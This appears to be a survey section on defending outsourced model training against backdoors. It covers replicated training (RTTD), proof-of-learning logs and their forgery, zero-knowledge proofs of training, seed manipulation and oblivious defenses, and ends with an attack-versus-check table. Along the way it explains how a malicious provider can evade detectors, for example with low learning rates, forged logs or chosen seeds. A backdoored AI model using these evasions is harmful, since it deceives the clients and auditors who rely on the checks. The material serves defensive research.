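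Jia and colleagues found that lowering the learning rate on poisoned examples can help a backdoor evade detection. They trained ten backdoored CIFAR-10 models at each of several rates, and Neural Cleanse, a backdoor detector, missed half of the models trained at a hundredth of the normal rate. The lower rate also weakens the backdoor, so the attacker has to balance the two effects.

### Sending the same work to several providers

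Jia and colleagues' method, Replicate Training To Detect (RTTD), makes no assumption about the backdoor. It relies on honest providers returning similar models for the same job, while a provider that also trains in a backdoor returns a different one.

The client divides the training run into short sub-runs and gives all of them to one provider, the primary. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, a sub-run was 2,000 steps, about five epochs, and a full run contained 45 of them. After each sub-run, the client downloads the weights. For some randomly chosen sub-runs, it also sends the same starting weights and instructions to the other providers. The sub-runs have to be short because small random differences build up during training, and after a long run even honestly trained models would differ so much that a backdoor could go undetected.

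The client then measures the distance between every pair of returned models. Jia and colleagues mostly used Zest, which compares how models behave and ignores their weights. Zest hides different parts of some reference images, records a model's answers to the masked copies, and estimates from these how much each part affects the model's answers. Two models are close if their estimates are similar.

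Suppose eight of 16 providers are honest. The providers form 120 pairs: 28 with two honest providers, 64 with one and 28 with none. The honest pairs should all have about the same small distance, and the other distances should vary widely if the dishonest providers use different backdoors. The client doesn't know which pairs are honest, so it sorts the 120 distances and finds the 28 consecutive values that vary least. If the primary is honest, seven of its 15 distances to the other providers should resemble these 28. The client checks this with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of two sets of numbers. It rejects the primary if a gap that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

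In each of 15 experiments with different datasets and settings, 8 of the 16 providers were malicious, each with its own backdoor. RTTD classified 239 of the 240 providers correctly (99.6%), detecting all 120 malicious ones and wrongly flagging one honest provider early in training. Jia and colleagues note that a stricter threshold of 0.1% would have avoided this error, but they made this observation after seeing the result. The abstract describes 99.6% as the share of malicious providers identified, but the figure also includes honest ones.

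They also tested attackers who knew how the method worked. A provider that lowered its learning rate could evade detection by a distance based on the weights, but not by Zest. Other attackers trained a clean model alongside the backdoored one and pushed the two to give the same answers on masked images. This reduced the distance but never brought it into the range for honest training, even when the attacker knew which reference images the client would use.

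### How many honest providers?

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needs about six honest providers to work well. With five providers in total, Jia and colleagues used a simpler outlier test. It made no errors, but they acknowledge that they chose its threshold to fit their own results.

With only three providers, two of them honest, the client can send the same job to each one five times and treat the 15 answers as if they came from 15 providers. In the experiment, the dishonest provider returned the same backdoored model each time, and the method still identified it. The method normally assumes that dishonest providers don't collude, but these five copies act like colluding providers. They are at zero distance from one another, so they form a tight cluster of their own. The method could still identify them because most of the 15 models were honest. Jia and colleagues expect many errors if the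 colluding models are at least as numerous as the honest ones.

Checking requires extra computing. If the client replicates nine of the 45 sub-runs on 16 providers, the other 15 providers perform 135 additional sub-runs, three times the original training. If the attacker tampered with only one sub-run, the client would have a 20% chance of checking it. If the attacker had to tamper with five to keep the backdoor from fading, the client would have about a 69% chance of checking at least one.

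### What replication takes for granted

RTTD can only detect a provider that departs from the client's instructions. If the team's own photographs contain poison, or its architecture has a hidden branch, every honest provider will reproduce the problem. Jia and colleagues exclude backdoors in architectures, software and hardware from their study. They mention attacks that only reorder clean data and argue, without testing it, that a batch chosen to plant a backdoor would produce an unusual update compared with random batches.

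The client also has to limit the randomness of honest training. When Jia and colleagues raised the client's learning rate tenfold, honest models differed so much that the method could no longer find their cluster. Zest works only for classifiers. RTTD was correct about all five providers when they fine-tuned a language model to sort news items by topic, but Jia and colleagues know of no comparable measure for models that write text.

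Replication cannot expose the random Fourier features backdoor if each provider draws its own random weights. Comparing a model with honestly trained ones is an efficient test, and the proof shows that no efficient test can detect this backdoor. For replication to expose it, the client would have to supply the random weights. RTTD allows this because the client chooses the starting weights.

### A log that others can replay

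Replication needs several providers during training. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed a log that someone can check afterwards. The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals and records which examples went into each batch, cryptographic signatures of those examples, and the hyperparameters. A verifier picks a saved set of weights W_t, repeats the next k steps with the recorded batches, and accepts that part of the log if

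d(W_{t+k}, W′_{t+k}) < δ

Here W_{t+k} is the next set of weights in the log, W′_{t+k} is the verifier's own result, d is a distance between sets of weights, and δ is a tolerance, needed because different hardware and software give slightly different results. For example, the log of a model with one weight might start at 0.40 and list the examples (x = 1, y = 2) and (x = 1, y = 0). With squared error and a learning rate of 0.1, the verifier computes a weight of 0.72 and then 0.576. With δ = 0.001, the verifier would accept a logged value of 0.5761 but not 0.6.

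The scheme's main purpose was to settle who owns a stolen model. A thief has the final weights but no log, and Jia, Yaghini and colleagues argued that reconstructing a log from those weights takes at least as much work as training. To save computation, their verifier checks only the largest updates in each epoch, assuming that a forger would need large updates.

A forger can also fake the log without working backwards. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang et al., 2021) describes how to invent saved weights that lead to the stolen model in steps smaller than the verifier's tolerance. If the stolen weight is 1.0 and the tolerance is 0.1, the forger can start at 0 and log 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and so on. The forger then alters the training examples slightly so that they produce almost no update. When the verifier replays the step from 0.05, the weight stays near 0.05, which is close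 enough to the logged 0.10 to pass.

Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), a group that includes most of the scheme's designers, found in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that this forgery worked only if the forger could choose a long interval between saved weights, and with it a loose tolerance. Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-100 test used an interval of 100 steps and a tolerance of 0.1, and the forgery failed when Fang and colleagues reduced both tenfold. Zhang and colleagues also proposed crafting examples that jump to the stolen weights in a single update, but no one has made this work. A CIFAR-100 image has 3,072 numbers, and the update would have to set about 270,000 weights.

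Fang and colleagues then designed forgeries that worked across different verifier settings and took a fraction of the computing resources earlier ones needed. One weakness they identified is that the verifier checks only the largest updates, which lets a forger choose what gets checked. The forger can include a few large updates from real training and invent smaller ones for the rest. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody can design a provably secure version without a better theory of how noise affects training and of whether many different runs could produce the same final weights.

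These forgeries were meant to let someone claim a stolen model with little computation, but a provider could use them similarly to hide poisoned photographs. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) explains that the same model can have two valid logs, one implying that it was trained on certain examples and the other implying that it wasn't. Even a genuine log only proves that the run followed the log. If the provider chose a harmful order for clean photographs, the verifier would replay that order and get the same model. To prevent this, the team would have to fix the order in advance.

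### Proving the run with cryptography

A zero-knowledge proof lets a trainer convince others that it did a calculation correctly without showing them the private data or weights. The trainer first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the data and weights but hides them. The trainer then converts each training step into exact arithmetic on whole numbers and proves that the results are right. Because the arithmetic is exact, the verifier does not have to allow for noise.

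Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is matrix multiplication, in which every result is a long sum. The sumcheck protocol proves such a sum in a few rounds. Suppose the trainer claims that f(a, b) = 2a + 3b + ab sums to 11 over the four combinations of a and b equal to 0 or 1. The trainer adds f(a, 0) and f(a, 1) and sends the result, 5a + 3. The verifier checks that its values at a = 0 and a = 1 add up to 11 (3 + 8), then picks a random number for a, say 4, which gives 23. The trainer sends f(4, b) = 8 + 7b, and the verifier checks that its values at b = 0 and b = 1 add up to 23 (8 + 15). The verifier then picks a random number for b, say 5, which gives 43, and uses the commitment to check that f(4, 5) = 43.

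A trainer who claimed 12 would have to send a line other than 5a + 3. Two different lines meet at most once, so unless the random a is that meeting point, the trainer has to defend another false claim and eventually fails. Real systems choose a from about 2²⁵⁴ numbers, so it almost never lands on the meeting point. A sum of a million terms needs only about 20 rounds. For operations that are not sums or products, such as the exponentials in a language model, the trainer proves that each pair of input and output appears in an agreed table.

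Such a proof is quick to check but slow to produce. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that many proof systems use numbers about 256 bits wide, while AI hardware uses 8 or 16, and that the proof must account for every intermediate value. Proving one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-weight model requires allocating about 2.9 terabytes of graphics memory in total, but the work fits on one card because the system processes one layer at a time.

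Researchers have therefore chosen fairly small models or narrow tasks. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) proves that every update to an image classifier was computed correctly. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) prove that fine-tuning was done correctly with LoRA, a method that saves computation by freezing the original weights and training small matrices added to them. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves how well a finished model scores on inputs that an auditor chooses, but not how the model was trained.

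| Work | Model | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | Image classifier, 10 million weights | 15 minutes per update on 16 images | 0.13 seconds |
| Liao and colleagues | Language models, 3 to 13 billion weights | 122 to 249 seconds per update on one example, plus 156 to 554 seconds for commitments | 1.9 to 3.7 seconds |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Language model, size not reported | 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per update | 0.18 seconds for the whole run |
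| Liang and colleagues | Language models, 1.1 to 13 billion weights | 41 to 131 seconds per audit, for the operations measured | Under 0.5 seconds |

The times come from different hardware and settings, so they can't be used to rank the systems, but they do show how far full proofs are from ordinary use. At 15 minutes per update on 16 images, one epoch of CIFAR-10 would take about 33 days to prove. Proving time depends heavily on the design, and Liao and colleagues mention an earlier system, zkDL, that is much faster on image classifiers. For LoRA, Xia and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with Liao and colleagues' paper, report that proving a training step takes about a thousand times as long as the step itself. An hour of fine-tuning would then need about six weeks of proving on the same hardware. Their largest test, an update of a 13-billion-weight model on 2,048 tokens, took 327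 seconds on a card with 80 gigabytes of memory and would not fit on one with 40.

None of these systems proves the pretraining of a language model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) attributes the difficulty to training being long, involving randomness and having steps that each depend on the one before. The survey also describes ZkAudit, in which a developer proves that committed weights came from training on committed data and can later answer an auditor's questions about both without revealing them. An auditor could then check a private dataset and know that it was the one the developer trained on.

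Liang and colleagues' approach is practical because the computation it requires does not depend on the length of training. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test inputs, so the developer cannot tailor the model to those inputs. As a check for backdoors, the approach amounts to a black-box test of the committed model, and it would miss a backdoor unless the auditor's inputs happened to include the trigger.

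### When the provider chooses the seed

A proof of training takes the starting weights and other random numbers as given. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025), in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, warn that a trainer who picks the random seed can bias the model even while running the algorithm correctly. They propose proving instead that the resulting model is close to the mathematically best one.

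This works for convex problems, in which the loss is shaped like a single bowl and every run should end near the same point. For example, the loss (w − 3)² has gradient 2(w − 3), so a gradient of 0.02 means w is 0.01 from the best value, whatever seed or path led there. The losses of ordinary neural networks have many low points, so there is no single best model to compare with. The guarantee also covers only the part of a model that training adjusts. In random Fourier features, choosing the weights that combine the features can be a convex problem. A provider could hide a backdoor in the features and then solve that problem perfectly.

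Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues discussed remedies for tampered randomness in their 2022 work on undetectable backdoors. The simplest is for the client to supply the random numbers and require a proof that training used them. Alternatively, the provider can prove that it drew the numbers correctly, or several servers, at least one of which is honest, can generate them together using a coin-flipping protocol.

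The bank and Snoogle each choose a random string and publish a commitment to it. They then reveal the strings and combine them, writing 1 wherever the two differ and 0 elsewhere, so 0110 and 1011 give 1101. If the bank's string is random, so is the result, whatever Snoogle chose. The commitments stop Snoogle from waiting to see the bank's string and picking its own to fit. Snoogle could still refuse to reveal its string if it disliked the result, so the bank should treat a refusal as cheating rather than start again.

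A provider that can choose only the seed of a secure generator has much less power. For a Fourier key fixed in advance, an honestly sampled feature has about a 1 in 10 chance of landing within 0.05 of a half-integer, so the chance that 100 features all do is about 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. The provider could still train with many seeds and keep the model whose mistakes suited it best.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also argue that all these schemes are suited only to clients that know exactly what training they want and just lack the computing power. A bank that hires Snoogle for its expertise has no specification of its own to check the training against.

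### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Another of their remedies is for the bank to add random noise to each input when it uses the model, as in the noise-based certificates described earlier. This works only if the noise is larger than the attacker's change, and an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make a bigger change. The noise may also ruin the model's answers to unaltered inputs, as random shifts did in Collins and colleagues' Fourier model.

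Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, add that the attacker can corrupt the model's answers for everything near a chosen input. The model would then give the same wrong answer for all the noisy copies. They instead query the model at points that may be far from the input and calculate the right answer from the results.

They illustrate this with a program that adds numbers modulo n but gets a random 15% of sums wrong. With n = 100, 37 + 85 should give 22. The user computes this indirectly by drawing a random number, say 50, and asking the program for 37 + 50, which is 87, then 85 − 50, which is 35, and finally 87 + 35, which is 22. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, and the majority result over many random draws is almost always right, even though the user never finds out which sums the program gets wrong.

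The example depends on the errors being random. An attacker could corrupt only the sums that equal 22, which are 1% of the total, and the last question would fail every time. For machine learning models, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues choose questions that are related to one another but individually distributed like ordinary inputs, so a model with good average accuracy will usually answer them correctly. For example, if the true score of a loan application is 3 times income plus 2 times age, the score for (10, 4) equals the sum of the scores for (7, 1) and (3, 3). The bank can calculate 23 + 15 = 38 without using the model's answer to the suspicious application.

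They prove that such methods work in these cases:

- If the true labels are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function of yes-or-no inputs, the bank can produce an entire clean model. These functions are combinations of parity checks (whether the number of "yes" answers in some group is odd) that each carry substantial weight. They include shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few inputs.
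- If the true labels are close to a linear function or a polynomial, the bank can correct the answer to one input at a time, with high probability and up to a small error.

The methods need only black-box access and, unlike rebuilding a trigger rule, no known triggers. They also allow the attacker to choose the input, which Christiano and colleagues' rules forbid. The bank can check anything they assume about the model, but they also assume that the true relationship between inputs and labels has one of these simple forms. Nobody has shown that this assumption holds for photographs of road signs, and Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that similar techniques could work on real models.

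### Attacks and checks compared

In the table below, "yes" means a check should expose the attack, and "partly" means it does so only sometimes or under extra conditions. T marks pairs of an attack and a check that researchers have tested, P marks results that follow from a proof, and I marks inferences from how the attack and the check work. Weight inspection includes automatic detectors such as Neural Cleanse, and randomness tests include tools such as RNGGuard. Replay assumes a genuine log, and replication assumes enough honest providers, all using the client's code and starting weights. The row on random weights assumes the provider draws those weights itself.

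Only eight of the 48 pairs are marked T. A "yes" for code review also assumes that someone reads the code, and few of the students in Kim and colleagues' study tried to.

| Attack | Data audit | Weight inspection | Code review | Randomness tests | Replay | Replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider contributes poisoned examples | Partly, T | Partly, T | No, I | No, I | No, I | No, I |
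| Provider secretly trains on poisoned examples | No, I | Partly, T | No, I | No, I | Yes, I | Yes, T |
| Harmful order of clean examples | No, I | Unknown | Partly, I | Partly, I | Partly, I | Yes, I |
| Rearranged starting weights | No, I | Yes, I | Yes, I | Partly, I | Partly, I | No, I |
| Altered loss code | No, I | No, T | Yes, I | No, I | No, I | No, I |
| Hidden branch in the architecture | No, T | No, I | Partly, T | No, I | No, I | No, I |
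| Trigger that works only after compilation | No, I | No, T | No, I | No, I | Partly, I | Does not apply |
| Pattern hidden in random weights | No, P | No, P | No, I | No, P | No, I | No, I |
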